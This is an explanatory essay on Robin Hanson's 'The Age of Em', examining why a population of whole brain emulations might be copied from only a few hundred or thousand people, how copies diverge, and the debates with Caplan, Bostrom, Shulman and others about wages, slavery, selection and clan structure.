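# Copy clans: would a population copied from a few people still be humanity?

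## Emulated minds, copies and clans

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular human brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person would. Nobody has built one. Futurists and novelists have written about the idea for decades, mostly asking whether such a model would be conscious, whether it would be the same person as its source, and when it might arrive. In *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018), the economist Robin Hanson asked what sort of society would form if emulations were cheap. He concluded that they would displace humans in most jobs and that most emulations would be copies of about a thousand people. He calls all the copies of one human a clan. A world of copy clans might contain trillions of minds descended from so few people.

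### From a brain to a program

The book's *Introduction* and first chapters define an emulation, or "em", by how engineers would make it. They would scan one human brain to record the features of its cells and the connections between them, then build a computer model that processes signals according to those features and connections. If the model is good enough, it responds to the world much as the original person would. Someone could talk with it and persuade it to take a job.

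A program can also imitate a person without being an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves "emulation" for a model that reproduces the internal causes of behaviour at some chosen level of biological detail, and calls a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. Its example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can reproduce the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The members of an emulated clan would therefore start with everything their source knew, including what that person never wrote down.

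To make an emulation, researchers first record the activity of the living brain. After death, they fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, image the sections and trace every neuron through them. Finally, they build a model, tune it until it reproduces the recordings, and test it both against recordings they held back and in a simulated or robotic body. The slicing destroys the brain, and Hanson expects the earliest scans to be destructive too, so the first clan founders would not live to meet their copies.

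Human emulation is a long way off. Complete wiring maps at the level of single synapses exist only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest human piece, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain, and researchers have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. In May 2026 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* put full emulations of the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish three to eight years off and a human one a few decades away. By its own description, the company Eon Systems has already run an emulated fly brain inside a simulated body, as Futurism reported in *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. Current models of this kind mostly leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how circuits behave.

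### Copies and clans

At any instant, a running emulation is a very large set of stored values that describe the connections in the model and the current state of each part. A computer can copy those values to a second machine of the same kind and start it. The second machine then runs a mind with the same memories, skills and habits as the first. The two minds begin to differ as soon as they have different experiences. Karnofsky argues in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* that digital people could be copied instantly and accurately because any program can.

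Biological reproduction passes on much less than copying an emulation does. A surgeon's daughter gets half of her mother's genes and none of her training. An emulation can be trained once and then copied a thousand times, and the copies can start work the next morning. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to archive themselves at least once every five minutes of their own experience. An employer could start new copies from any of these archives years later.

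Here, the original is the biological human whose brain was scanned. A copy is one running emulation, made from either the original's scan or another copy. The clan is every copy that traces back to the same original. Two members of a clan may share little recent history. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* illustrates this with a bar full of Elon Musks, some of whom branched off in 2105 and others in 2120. They all remember Musk's human life, but the 2105 Musks lack many of the later memories that shaped the 2120 Musks.

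### The scenario in *The Age of Em*

Hanson assumes that emulations are cheap to make, markets are competitive and regulation is light, then applies standard economics, physics and social science to one topic after another. Slate Star Codex describes a company with a thousand openings for programmers that finds one excellent programmer and copies her a thousand times. Nobody needs to hire the second-best candidate, so a small number of people end up supplying most of the workforce. Because the supply of workers is almost unlimited, pay falls to near the cost of renting the hardware a worker runs on. Hanson thinks that a thousand scanned humans competing for jobs, together with a thousand useful small adjustments to their minds, would bring almost all wages within about a factor of four of that cost.

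Hanson expects most emulations to come from the thousand humans best suited to the work, but he also allows for smaller clans, which the large ones discriminate against. Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, makes the stronger claim that people will upload only "a few hundred, perhaps as many as a thousand" brains. It also puts billions or even trillions of copies in each clan, whereas the *Introduction* gives "many billions (and perhaps trillions)" for the whole population. A trillion emulations spread over a thousand clans would average a billion per clan.

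Hanson expects this economy to double every month or so, and perhaps every few weeks. He bases the estimate partly on how long factories now take to produce their own mass in machinery, which would limit growth once labour could be made as quickly as machines. He also extrapolates from past growth. By his figures, the forager population doubled about every 250,000 years and the farming population about every 1,000, while the industrial economy doubles about every 15. Hanson acknowledges that three past eras are a thin basis for a trend, and calls the predictions he draws from it "clearly fantastic". Monthly doubling would multiply the economy by about 4,000 in one year and 17 million in two. He expects the era to last only a year or two before something stranger replaces it.

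Emulations can run at different speeds, at a cost roughly proportional to the speed. Hanson's typical worker runs about a thousand times faster than a human, so it experiences nearly three years in one calendar day.

Most of the copies running at any moment would be short-lived. Hanson calls them spurs: a worker splits off a copy to do a task of an hour or a few hours, and the copy then ends or retires to a much slower speed. Slate Star Codex explains the economics with the example of an emulated surgeon. She has one good night's sleep, and the hospital saves that state. It starts a copy, lets it operate until it tires, deletes it and starts another from the saved state. The hospital never has to run her through another night's sleep. Hanson puts the saving at a factor of two or three. Whatever a spur learns is lost when it is deleted, so spurs suit tasks that involve little learning.

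He thinks that emulations would see the end of a spur as a question of what to remember, and would feel little of the fear that people have of dying. The reviewer for Reason doubts this and sees a large potential source of conflict, because every spur is a fully aware mind with its own identity. The best reply is that some people would accept the arrangement, they would be the ones who volunteer for copying, and their copies would fill the economy. That explains why the workforce might not rebel, but it has no bearing on whether ending a spur is a death.

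The longer-lived copies would be middle-aged or older, since employers would copy workers near the peak of their productivity. Hanson expects minds to grow inflexible within a few centuries of experience and then to end or retire. Retirement would cost little because retired minds could run slowly. If a year at normal speed costs $100, a year at a thousandth of that speed costs ten cents, which 1% interest on $10 of savings would cover for as long as the civilisation lasts.

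Biological humans cannot earn wages against competitors who work for the price of electricity and hardware, so they live on what they own, far from the emulations' hot, dense cities. Hanson expects their share of the world's wealth to fall while the total rises fast, and he compares them to today's retirees, whom younger people seldom rob or kill. The comparison is more reassuring for people who own shares or land than for those whose only asset is the ability to work, and Hanson advises moving one's assets away from wages beforehand. Reason predicts that the comfortable period "won't last long", as quicker minds outcompete the owners and take control of resources. Hanson concedes that a collapse or a revolution among the emulations could kill the humans too, and that outcomes for people so marginal to the new economy are hard to predict.

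Hanson expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of the futures that meet his key assumptions, and in at least 10% of futures overall. Karnofsky, whose own essay draws heavily on Hanson's book, finds it overly specific in many places and does not expect a real world of digital people to resemble it closely. One of Hanson's key assumptions was that when emulations arrived, other kinds of artificial intelligence would be less than halfway to human ability, leaving a long period of demand for copied human workers. Progress in AI since 2016 makes that order of events look much less likely. The concentration on a few originals doesn't require the full scenario, only minds that are cheap to copy, buyers who want the best of them, and no rule to stop the copying.

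### Three quantities and two questions

Discussions of populations of copies often fail to distinguish the number of minds, the number of originals and the amount of difference between copies. The company with a thousand programming jobs shows how these can vary separately.

| How the company fills 1,000 jobs | Minds running | Originals | Difference between the workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| It runs one emulation each of 1,000 different people | 1,000 | 1,000 | As wide as among any 1,000 programmers |
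| It copies one programmer 1,000 times this morning | 1,000 | 1 | A few hours of experience |
| It copied one programmer 1,000 times long ago and gave each copy a different career | 1,000 | 1 | Decades of separate experience on top of the same starting mind |

The number of minds can change greatly within a day, because a worker can split off a thousand spurs in the morning and end them at night. Speed also complicates the count. A retiree running at a thousandth of human speed is one mind but has a thousandth of a human's experience per calendar day, so Hanson weights the population by speed for some purposes.

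The number of originals changes far more slowly, because it rises only when another person is scanned. It also doesn't show the relative sizes of the clans, and the abstract of *Variations*, a chapter of Hanson's book, forecasts that the top few clans will slowly gain a larger share of both jobs and capital.

Copies start out identical and become more different as they have separate experiences. Hanson leaves open whether identity fades gradually as copies diverge or breaks at some point. We therefore can't infer from a forecast of a trillion minds how varied they would be, and a population copied from a thousand originals could include more than a thousand kinds of life.

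People who worry about Hanson's future may also have either of two concerns. They may fear for the billions whom nobody copied, who might keep their property and live well or might lose everything. Or they may object that the later population would descend from only about one in every eight million people now alive. Resolving one concern would not resolve the other. Every biological human could retire rich while a thousand clans dominated the future. Or engineers could scan every person on Earth, preserving the full range of human minds, and everyone still in a body could then have their property seized.

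Hanson thinks that the transition would probably make most humans materially better off, but also that the descendants of a tiny fraction of them would dominate what came next. He compares this with earlier transitions. When early humans displaced their relatives, all but one subspecies died out, and even the Neanderthals contributed only a few percent of our DNA. Farming spread its gains more widely and industry more widely still, a trend that emulation would reverse.

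The composition of the later population is a separate problem from the usual doubts about machine minds. The economist Bryan Caplan, on Econlib (2016), complained that Hanson tacitly treats emulations as just as human as his readers. An author who was really undecided, Caplan argued, would have given about half the book to biological humans, and Hanson gave them about 2%. Set that dispute aside and assume, as Karnofsky does openly, that the copies are people: an emulation is faithful, so that it thinks and acts as its original would, and it is conscious, so that its life matters to it as ours do to us. Whatever remains troubling must then come from the small number of originals. The questions it raises are these:

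1. Why would a few originals supply most of the population, and what could prevent it?
2. How far do copies of one person grow apart, and does a clan of a billion contain one person or many?
3. How much of the variety among human beings can a few hundred or a thousand originals carry?
4. What does a population of near-identical minds lose in invention and in its resistance to shocks?
5. Is a world better for containing more copies of the same people?
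6. In what sense, if any, could a few originals represent humanity?
7. If only their copies went on, would humanity have survived?

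## Why a few originals would supply most of the population

Today, a hospital that needs another surgeon has to find someone who has already trained for a decade or more, and that person can operate in only one theatre at a time. Copying a trained surgeon would remove both limits. Hanson's argument that a few originals would supply most of the population depends on this change, and on the assumptions that employers compete on cost and that nobody stops them.

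### How copying pushes wages down to the cost of hardware

In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson split the wage for any type of job into parts. The wage must cover the cost of renting and running the computer, a share of the cost of training, and whatever extra payoff will get two productive emulations to compete for the work:

wage = hardware cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + payoff needed for competition

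Suppose training a worker costs $200,000 and each copy then works 10,000 hours. A single copy would have to earn an extra $20 an hour to repay the training. With 1,000 copies, each would have to earn an extra two cents an hour, and with a million, two thousandths of a cent. An employer who makes many copies can therefore afford to spend heavily on training one person. Hanson adds that employers would want their trainees to vary a great deal and their workers to vary very little. They could train many versions of a candidate and copy only the one that turned out best.

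As long as a copy earns more than its computer costs, somebody can profit by renting another computer and starting another copy. The new copies compete for work and push wages down toward the cost of the hardware. High wages can encourage people to have children too, but a child takes about two decades to join the workforce. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) estimates in *The Future of Human Evolution* that a population of uploads, his word for emulations, could double in days or less. Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population, so unrestricted copying would soon lower it. A welfare programme that guaranteed every upload an income and let uploads copy themselves without limit would go bankrupt even if the economy grew extremely fast.

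Hanson wants so many scans because they would increase competition among originals. An original with no close rival could hold out for high pay, because employers would have nobody else to copy. The thousand scans and thousand adjustments behind his factor-of-four estimate would supply the rivals. Hanson also expects most wage premiums to vanish, leaving all emulations who earn a wage with roughly the same pay. The most sought-after mind would then differ from an average one in the number of copies at work, and hardly at all in what each copy earns.

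### Why a small advantage can win all the jobs

Less productive workers stay employed today by charging less and by serving customers their rivals are too busy to take. A decorator who takes 3% longer than her rival can offer a slightly lower hourly rate. An emulation paid barely more than its hardware cost can't cut its rate. Its computer costs as much to rent as a faster emulation's, so every wall it paints costs the customer more. The faster emulation is also never too busy, because the employer can start another copy of it.

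Employers who search more widely also find a better top candidate. Suppose that productivity follows a bell curve and that the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far people differ from the average, is 20% of average output. The expected results are as follows.

| Candidates | Expected best, in standard deviations above average | Output of the best | Lead over the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
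| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.65 times average | About 4% |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 1.97 times average | About 2% |
| 8 billion | 6.4 | 2.28 times average | About 1% |

The best worker in a pool of a million people produces about a fifth more than the best in a pool of a thousand, so employers have a reason to keep scanning after they find somebody good. But the best worker's lead over the runner-up shrinks as the pool grows, so in a very large pool the best worker may take the jobs by a margin that employers struggle to measure.

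The early pool of candidates would be much smaller than humanity, because the first scans destroy the brain and employers could choose only among people who agreed to that. Hanson expects these first volunteers to be at the peak of their careers, with younger people, who learn better, following later. A clan founded by the best of a thousand early volunteers could face a much stronger rival once scanning became safe.

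In *Boost For Being Best*, Hanson estimates what the best clan's lead over the runner-up is worth. He assumes that a 70-hour week gives the highest output and that the two best clans don't coordinate on the wages they accept. The best clan could then take about 20 extra minutes of leisure a day, or two minutes per working hour, and still be as good value to employers as the runner-up. That corresponds to a lead of about 3%. He considers this an underestimate, partly because age limits shrink the pool and partly because more people have abilities very far from the average than a bell curve predicts.

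### Hanson's estimates of concentration

In his book, Hanson predicts that most wages will go to the 1,000 most productive clans. In slides for his talks he puts the number at about 300, and an earlier essay has the same range. In *The Future of Inequality*, he expects most of the trillions of emulations to come from "a few hundred well-known clans". He expects a few clans to dominate each occupation, much as a few firms now dominate each type of product, but thinks probably no single clan would hold more than a third of the total.

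He models this with Zipf's law, a power law under which the size of each item is inversely proportional to its rank. He applies the law to personal wealth and the size of firms, and reasons about clans by analogy. If 1,000 clans followed it, the second would be half as large as the first, the third a third as large, and the last a thousandth as large. The shares must add up to one, so the largest clan's share is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000), or 13.4%. The top ten clans would contain 39% of the population and the top hundred 69%. In a population of a trillion, the largest clan would have 134 billion members and the smallest 134 million. The largest would contain more than a third of the population only if there were ten clans or fewer, so the law is consistent with Hanson's ceiling.

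The rule for clan sizes does not by itself explain Hanson's cut-off at a thousand clans. If all eight billion people alive founded clans, and sizes followed the same rule all the way down, the top 1,000 would contain only 32% of the population. They would lose their majority once about 1.8 million clans existed, so something else has to keep the small clans out. The wage floor would exclude some of them, because a slightly worse worker could not survive on a lower wage. Familiarity would exclude some of the others. Hanson thinks that people would prefer to deal with types they had come to know over a lifetime, as foragers did, and that everyone would know the leading clans by a single name, such as "John". Even if a newcomer were as good as John, its employer would have to go to the trouble of finding out what it was like.

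### Whether concentration could happen in a year or two

A clan could take over by growing faster than its rivals during the year or two that Hanson gives the era. If the economy doubles every week, which is at the fast end of his range, a typical clan might double each week while a better one multiplies by 2.02, or 1% more. Over two years, the better clan would gain on the typical one by a factor of only 2.8 (1.01 to the power 104). With a 10% advantage each week, the factor would be about 20,000.

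Hanson's working figure is one doubling a month, or 24 in two years, which reduces these factors to 1.3 and 10. With a 1% advantage per doubling, a clan that started at the same size as its rival would need 694 doublings to outnumber it by a thousand to one, which would take more than 13 years at one doubling a week.

The leading candidates in a large pool would probably differ by a few percent, so growth at these rates would leave hundreds of clans of similar size when the era ended. Clan sizes could differ more if clans had to pay for new copies out of their own savings, because a clan that earns 3% more than its hardware costs can save something, while a rival that only covers those costs saves nothing.

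Direct hiring works much faster. A firm with a thousand programming jobs can give every candidate the same task, choose the one that offers the best value, and fill all the posts at once. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work, so much of the workforce would turn over every day, and an employer could switch clans the next morning. Switching would cost more where workers learn on the job. In a comment under Caplan's review, Hanson points out that many workers learn useful things about their customers, tools and suppliers. A copy that has served the same customers for years may be worth more than a newcomer from a better clan.

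This also makes concentration less dependent on Hanson's most disputed forecast, that the economy would double every month. Caplan puts the chance of this at one in a million at most, even if emulations arrive, because faster growth runs into more and more bottlenecks, such as zoning, regulation and natural resources. He would be amazed if emulations doubled today's growth rate. At double today's rate, 104 doublings would take nearly 800 years, but a company could still replace its accountants with copies of the best one in an afternoon.

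### Which people employers would choose

Employers who select for productivity also unintentionally select for the traits that tend to accompany it. Based on research on productive people today, Hanson predicts that emulations will tend to be smart, determined, conscientious, agreeable, extraverted and mindful, and rarely neurotic. He also expects them to be married, religious and early risers. They would work perhaps 12 hours of each day they experience, and would be about as elite as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists.

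Some of these predictions are more reliable than others. Married people may earn more today because a spouse helps at home, or because high earners find it easier to marry, and neither cause necessarily applies to software. The method also predicts only modest shifts in most traits. If conscientiousness correlates at 0.2 with productivity, founders 4.9 standard deviations above average in productivity will average only about one standard deviation above it in conscientiousness. On a bell curve, roughly one founder in six would still be less conscientious than the average person.

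Caplan thinks that most of this portrait is close to the opposite of what would happen. If employers can pick anybody, he asks, why wouldn't they pick the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life who serve without complaint? In a later post, Caplan (2016) argued that most people would not regard emulations as human, so the law would not protect them. Their creators would decide which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in. The only selfish reason not to enslave a worker, he argued, is ignorance of what the worker can do, and copying removes that ignorance. An owner could start a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives, record what they achieved, and punish any later copy that fell short. In answer to Hanson, Caplan (2016) added that docile originals would save owners the resources needed to torture and frighten them, and would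 be unlikely to organise a revolt.

Caplan's argument depends heavily on owners knowing what each worker can do. An owner who doesn't know has to guess at quotas, and Caplan notes that a threat to execute everyone below the 90th percentile would mean killing 90% of the workforce. Copies of one person have nearly the same abilities, so an owner could set a demanding quota that almost all of them could meet. His example of terror working on complex tasks is a single project, in which Stalin's nuclear scientists feared execution and built a bomb quickly. He accepts that Soviet and Nazi forced labour was normally unproductive, but he attributes this to the camps' main purpose, which was to crush enemies.

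Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, challenged the claim about information in a comment beneath Caplan's post. He argued that trial runs reveal a worker's ability only if tasks stay much the same for long stretches of the worker's own time. If a human owner checks on typical emulations once a day, three or four years pass for them between checks, which McCluskey compares to the longest sea voyages of past centuries. The fastest managers would do something like millennia of work between checks. He expects a company under tight human control to lose to one that gives its managers discretion. An owner could appoint fast overseers, but would then have to trust them.

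Hanson answered Caplan in a series of posts. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he argues that the few hundred most productive people alive are the best guide to what emulations would be like, and that threats of pain are nothing like what motivates those people. He accepts that emulations may be somewhat more submissive than we are. But men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between 1820 and 1850, and we still recognise them as people like ourselves. In *My Caplan Turing Test*, he adds that docility would matter more than other qualities only if rebellion were frequent and costly, and that docile people do poorly at jobs that require creativity, initiative or persuasion.

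Two of Hanson's other replies are weaker. He argues that slavery pays little when wages are near subsistence, because a free worker costs hardly more than a slave. This is true at subsistence wages, but by his own estimate some wages could be nearly four times the hardware cost, and enslaving those workers would save an owner up to three-quarters of their cost. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he also argues that since the first scans are destructive, the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or be murdered. But volunteers can be deceived about how their copies will live, and a thief can run a stolen copy regardless of what its original was promised.

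The historical evidence is also inconclusive. Hanson reviewed the research in *The Future of Slavery* and found no reason to expect emulations to be complete slaves with no human personality. Bradley Hansen (2016) replied in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* that the review was too quick, and that some of its statements were wrong and others open to dispute.

Employers might lose little output by insisting on docility. Suppose docility is unrelated to productivity and an employer will copy only people from the most docile 1%. Out of a million candidates, 10,000 remain, and the best of them should be 3.9 standard deviations above average in productivity, instead of 4.9. With the same 20% spread as before, the employer loses about 10% of output. An employer with only 1,000 volunteers must choose among ten people and loses about 21%. Caplan's prediction therefore becomes more plausible as scanning becomes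 more common. It would fail if docility strongly reduced performance, as Hanson believes it does in creative work. Employers might well choose docile clans for routine tasks that are easy to measure, and independent-minded ones for the rest.

In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson quotes Caplan's complaint that the entire analysis depends on who gets emulated, and that no standard academic theory answers this. Caplan is right that none does, and the disagreement has large effects. When Hanson invited him to check five random pages of the book, Caplan judged them 80% wrong. Hanson counted only 63% wrong from the same details, and attributed half of that to Caplan taking "robot-like" very literally.

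Both accounts end with few originals, and selecting for docility would make those originals more alike. Caplan calls his scenario a great outcome because he doubts that emulations would feel anything. If they are conscious, his scenario is slavery on an unprecedented scale.

### Selection after the clans have formed

After choosing their clans, employers could keep selecting by comparing altered copies of the same person. The Slate Star Codex review predicts that they would suppress workers' sexual desire almost at once, add stimulants, and continue until workers think only about the task in front of them. Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em* that this underrates the value of human habits. Workers who take breaks get more done, a wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities, and people who look after their relationships often do better than people who attend only to their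 tasks. His reply fits minds that engineers can adjust only slightly, as his book assumes, but it applies less well to a later period in which engineers can take minds apart.

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* is about that later period. In one scenario, engineers learn to isolate parts of uploaded minds and connect them to parts of other minds. Uploads begin to outsource arithmetic, then language, then decisions about their own lives. Those that prefer to do these things themselves gradually lose out to more efficient competitors. Eventually there may be a rich and complex economy with no conscious beings left to benefit from it. In the other scenario, minds remain conscious but do nothing except repetitive, high-intensity work, because love, games, art and conversation no longer help anyone to compete.

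Bostrom doubts that these pleasures would survive as signals of quality, as a peacock's tail does. Many such displays serve sexual selection, which copying makes unnecessary, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would provide better evidence than a poem. He says he does not know whether these scenarios are the default, but he argues that if they are, market competition won't prevent them.

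He also describes how copies of a few people could come to dominate without any role for employers. Even if error-checking made every copy perfect, so that no new kind of mind could arise by mutation, some people alive today would upload, copy themselves as often as possible and give up their leisure to do so. Their copies would come to dominate because other people were less keen to copy themselves. The originals might therefore be the people who most wanted to multiply, whether or not they were the best at any job.

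Peter McCluskey, writing on Bayesian Investor, asks how the loss would occur. He uses X for whatever we value in a mind, such as consciousness or happiness. If X could disappear only in one identifiable step, people who cared about it could learn to recognise and avoid that step. It would be harder to avoid losing X in many small pieces, with each person giving up a millionth of what they value to double the rest. Each trade looks attractive, and none is an obvious place to stop. He is less worried about endless work, because he thinks designers could make minds that enjoy it without losing much of what he values.

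McCluskey expects altered copies to be only slightly more efficient than the copies they compete with, which would leave time to react. The growth rates above support him. A damaging variant that starts at 1% of the population and gains 10% on the rest with each weekly doubling would take 48 weeks to become the majority, or about nine centuries as experienced by a worker running a thousand times faster than a human. With a 1% advantage, it would take almost nine years. There would be much less time to react if employers chose the variant directly, since they could replace most of a workforce within days. Direct choice by employers is also how a few clans could take over within Hanson's one or two years, so anyone who expects rapid concentration should expect less warning of what selection might remove.

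### What could keep more originals in work

The most obvious limit on concentration is that different jobs need different people. Hanson expects team members to be alike in things like age but to bring different sources of information and styles of thinking. A second copy of the same analyst adds little to a discussion. If a thousand occupations each had three leading clans, they would need up to 3,000 originals, and fewer if some clans led in several fields. The need for different people would probably raise the number of originals from hundreds to thousands. It would reach millions only if jobs were far more finely divided, with a different best person for each.

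Clans would also have trouble checking their own members. Hanson thinks favouritism within clans would be a worse problem than favouritism within families is for us, and would make people trust experts less. Buyers who wanted an honest audit would have reason to hire from an unrelated clan. This would create work for more than one clan in each profession, though two or three might be enough.

Customers could pay for variety for its own sake. Hanson predicts that emulations living near subsistence would accept fewer kinds of product in return for lower prices, and their employers would presumably accept less variety among workers for the same reason. The biological humans who own much of the economy could afford to be choosier, and might want a doctor, a novelist or a companion who was not one of a billion copies. The number of originals this kept in work would depend on how much of the world's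 wealth these owners held and for how long.

A clan might limit its own numbers because its members disliked being so numerous or because scarcity raised their pay. It could raise pay only slightly, because employers would switch to another clan as soon as it charged more than its small lead was worth. The jobs it turned down would go to the next clan, so a widespread preference for small clans would spread work among more originals. Clans that agreed to restrict supply together could gain much more, but each would be tempted to cheat. io9 also reports that Hanson expects some emulations to let anyone copy them freely for any task. A single good "open source" worker could break a cartel in its trade.

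Laws could limit copying directly. If no person could have more than 1,000 copies running at once, a population of a trillion would need at least a billion originals. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could regulate copying, but says this would require strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. He told io9 that minimum wages would face similar trouble. Emulations would evade them by running hidden copies, enforcement might have to be draconian, and business would move to wherever the rules were lightest.

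Bostrom similarly argues that a government that taxed the most competitive kinds of mind, or subsidised the kinds we value, would fall behind others that did neither. He therefore thinks only a "singleton" could control the process, meaning a world order with one independent decision-making power at the top. It could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance or even a moral code that everyone enforced. He notes that creating one could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

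McCluskey is somewhat more hopeful. Countries cooperated to phase out CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and he thinks such agreements work when people agree on the goal, can measure it, and can catch violators easily. A limit on copies would be easier to measure than a rule protecting consciousness or happiness, because an inspector need only establish that two minds remember the same childhood. Finding the minds would be harder, and McCluskey thinks detecting small violations could require an authority able to inspect almost any software. Restrictions on scanners or large server farms might help until that equipment became easy to make. He also suggests that a world could tolerate violators controlling 1 or 2% of it and act only when they became more common.

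Whether the rest of the world could safely wait depends on how fast a region that allowed unlimited copying would grow. If the region started with a thousandth of the world's output and doubled it every month, while the rest grew as it does now, it would match everyone else in about ten months. That is barely enough time to negotiate a treaty. If Caplan is right that emulations would at most double today's growth rate, the same region would need about 150 years.

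## How far copies grow apart, and how many people a clan contains

Copies of one person start out identical and grow apart through separate experience. Two copies started from the same saved state would stay identical as long as they received the same inputs and random numbers. Once one of them talks to a customer the other never meets, their memories differ, and each difference affects what they notice and decide next.

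Copies can grow apart very quickly in calendar time. If two of Hanson's typical fast workers part on the first of the month, each will have 30 years of separate experience by the twelfth. But most copies would be spurs, which end too soon to grow that far apart. A spur that ends after an hour's work differs from the other spurs by only an hour of experience, and its replacement starts again from the saved state. How alike a clan's members stay therefore depends on how much of its work is done by long-lived copies and how much by spurs.

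### Why competition might favour resets

Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at the research institute now known as MIRI, argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that the short restarted lives would win. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He gives three reasons to think such groups would outcompete emulations that care mainly about their own survival.

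One is the gain from restarting a rested worker again and again, as in the example of the emulated surgeon. An employer who saved her state regularly could also restart her from the moment when she was least tired, distracted or bored. If a task needs background knowledge, one copy learns it first, and the employer then saves her state again. Shulman thinks such restarts could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

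Deletion also makes it practical for a clan to train thousands or millions of copies of a worker at a time, keep only the best, and use it as the template for the next round. The clan could test software changes that imitate drugs or brain surgery in the same way. Most such changes would damage the mind, so the method depends on being able to delete the failures. Some of the successful changes would work only on the clan that discovered them, so its lead could grow with each discovery.

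The last reason is trust. Investigators could learn what a person valued by putting copies of one saved state of that person through staged situations and inspecting their software. Copies would ordinarily drift away from those values as they gained experience, but copies that agreed to be deleted after a short time would not have time to drift. The clan could then produce any number of workers whose motives it already knew. Such a clan could restrict its own numbers and keep its pay up without courts or police, because no member would want to cheat.

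With wages near the cost of hardware, these advantages would leave emulations that insisted on staying alive unable to pay for their hardware. Shulman expects the same result in conflicts between states. If a surprise attack would destroy an enemy but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants, people who care about their own lives would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could restart its members on new hardware built with the captured resources, and would consider the loss little worse than an ordinary day's deletions.

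Not everyone would accept these terms, but employers would need only a few people who did. A soldier who is willing to die for her country might be willing to die a hundred million times, provided other copies took up her plans and commitments. Even someone who cared only about her own future selves would have a reason to cooperate. If she is about to become two copies and cares about both equally, she will get more of what she wants when each copy also cares about the other, so she would want to train herself to have that attitude before copying.

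The same method could staff an army or a police force with copies of one saved state, each replaced before it could change its mind. Shulman notes that such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He observes that successful species and organisations tend to share values closely on small scales and much less on large ones. People can also coordinate without shared values, and having them does not guarantee good coordination. If sharing values were more advantageous among emulations, he would expect the groups that did so to be a bit larger than today's, but far smaller than one group covering the world.

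His more specific objection is that if a clan runs only brief copies of one central member, the copies that adapt to particular jobs have no easy way to merge what they learned into a single mind. The version that does best on the average job may be much worse at each job than a specialist. He also thinks that making people more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility, because evolution and culture have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams.

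Hanson thinks property rights and contracts could deliver most of the gains Shulman describes. Before making a copy, an emulation can agree to the terms of the copy's life, including that the copy will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. This requires people to keep their agreements peacefully, which is less demanding than devotion to the clan. But such a contract suits short lives better than long ones. An hour-old spur is almost the same mind that agreed to the terms, whereas a copy that has lived apart for ten years may regard the agreement as someone else's.

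Arithmetic supports Hanson's view of specialisation. If a year at normal speed costs $100 in hardware, ten years of training costs $1,000. Spread over 1,000 copies that each work 10,000 hours, this adds a hundredth of a cent to an hourly hardware cost of just over one cent. The cost of teachers and failed trainees would raise the figure, but a clan could probably afford a separately trained line for every thousand workers. A line means one long-lived copy, with its own accumulated experience, and the spurs that branch from it. A clan of a billion could then contain a million lines.

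Shulman's case is stronger where an employer cares more about trust than experience, as with guards or inspectors. In both accounts, most of the minds running at any moment are short-lived copies that have barely diverged. The accounts differ on whether the few long-lived copies would diverge, and on how different they could become if they did.

### How different twins and cloned animals become

Nobody can yet observe two copies of a mind growing apart. Identical twins and cloned animals are the closest available cases, because they also start from a common source.

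Starting in 1979, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested more than 100 sets of twins or triplets who had been separated in infancy, spending a week on each set. In *Sources of human psychological differences* (1990), Thomas Bouchard and colleagues reported that about 70% of the variation in IQ was associated with genetic differences. Identical twins who had grown up apart were about as alike in personality, interests and social attitudes as those who had grown up together.

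On a scale with a standard deviation of 15 points, twins whose scores have a correlation of 0.70 still differ by about 9 points on average, compared with about 17 for two unrelated people. Some of the 9 points is noise, since one person's score also changes from test to test. *The Wilson Effect* (Bouchard, 2013), a later review of such studies, put the genetic share of IQ at about 80% from the age of 18 to 20 onwards, which would reduce the average gap between twins to between 7 and 8 points.

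Separated twins are less alike in narrower abilities. Bouchard, Segal and Lykken (1990), in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Special Mental Abilities*, compared 49 identical and 25 fraternal pairs on 15 subtests. The identical pairs had separated at about four months old and met again at about 30. The average correlation was 0.45 for identical pairs and 0.34 for fraternal pairs. At 0.45, differences between twins with the same genes account for more than half of the variation on a subtest.

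Researchers still argue about the Minnesota results. Joseph (2022), in *A Reevaluation of the 1990 “Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart” IQ*, objected that Bouchard's team had left out the IQ correlations for fraternal twins, the natural control, and that the correlations for identical and fraternal twins did not differ significantly. Bouchard (2023), in *The Garden of Forking Paths*, replied that Joseph relied on discredited sources and that his accusations of questionable research practices were unsubstantiated. The exact genetic share matters less for copies, because they share everything that twins do and far more. But if the twins were alike partly because their homes were alike, the figures would understate how far very different lives could push two copies apart.

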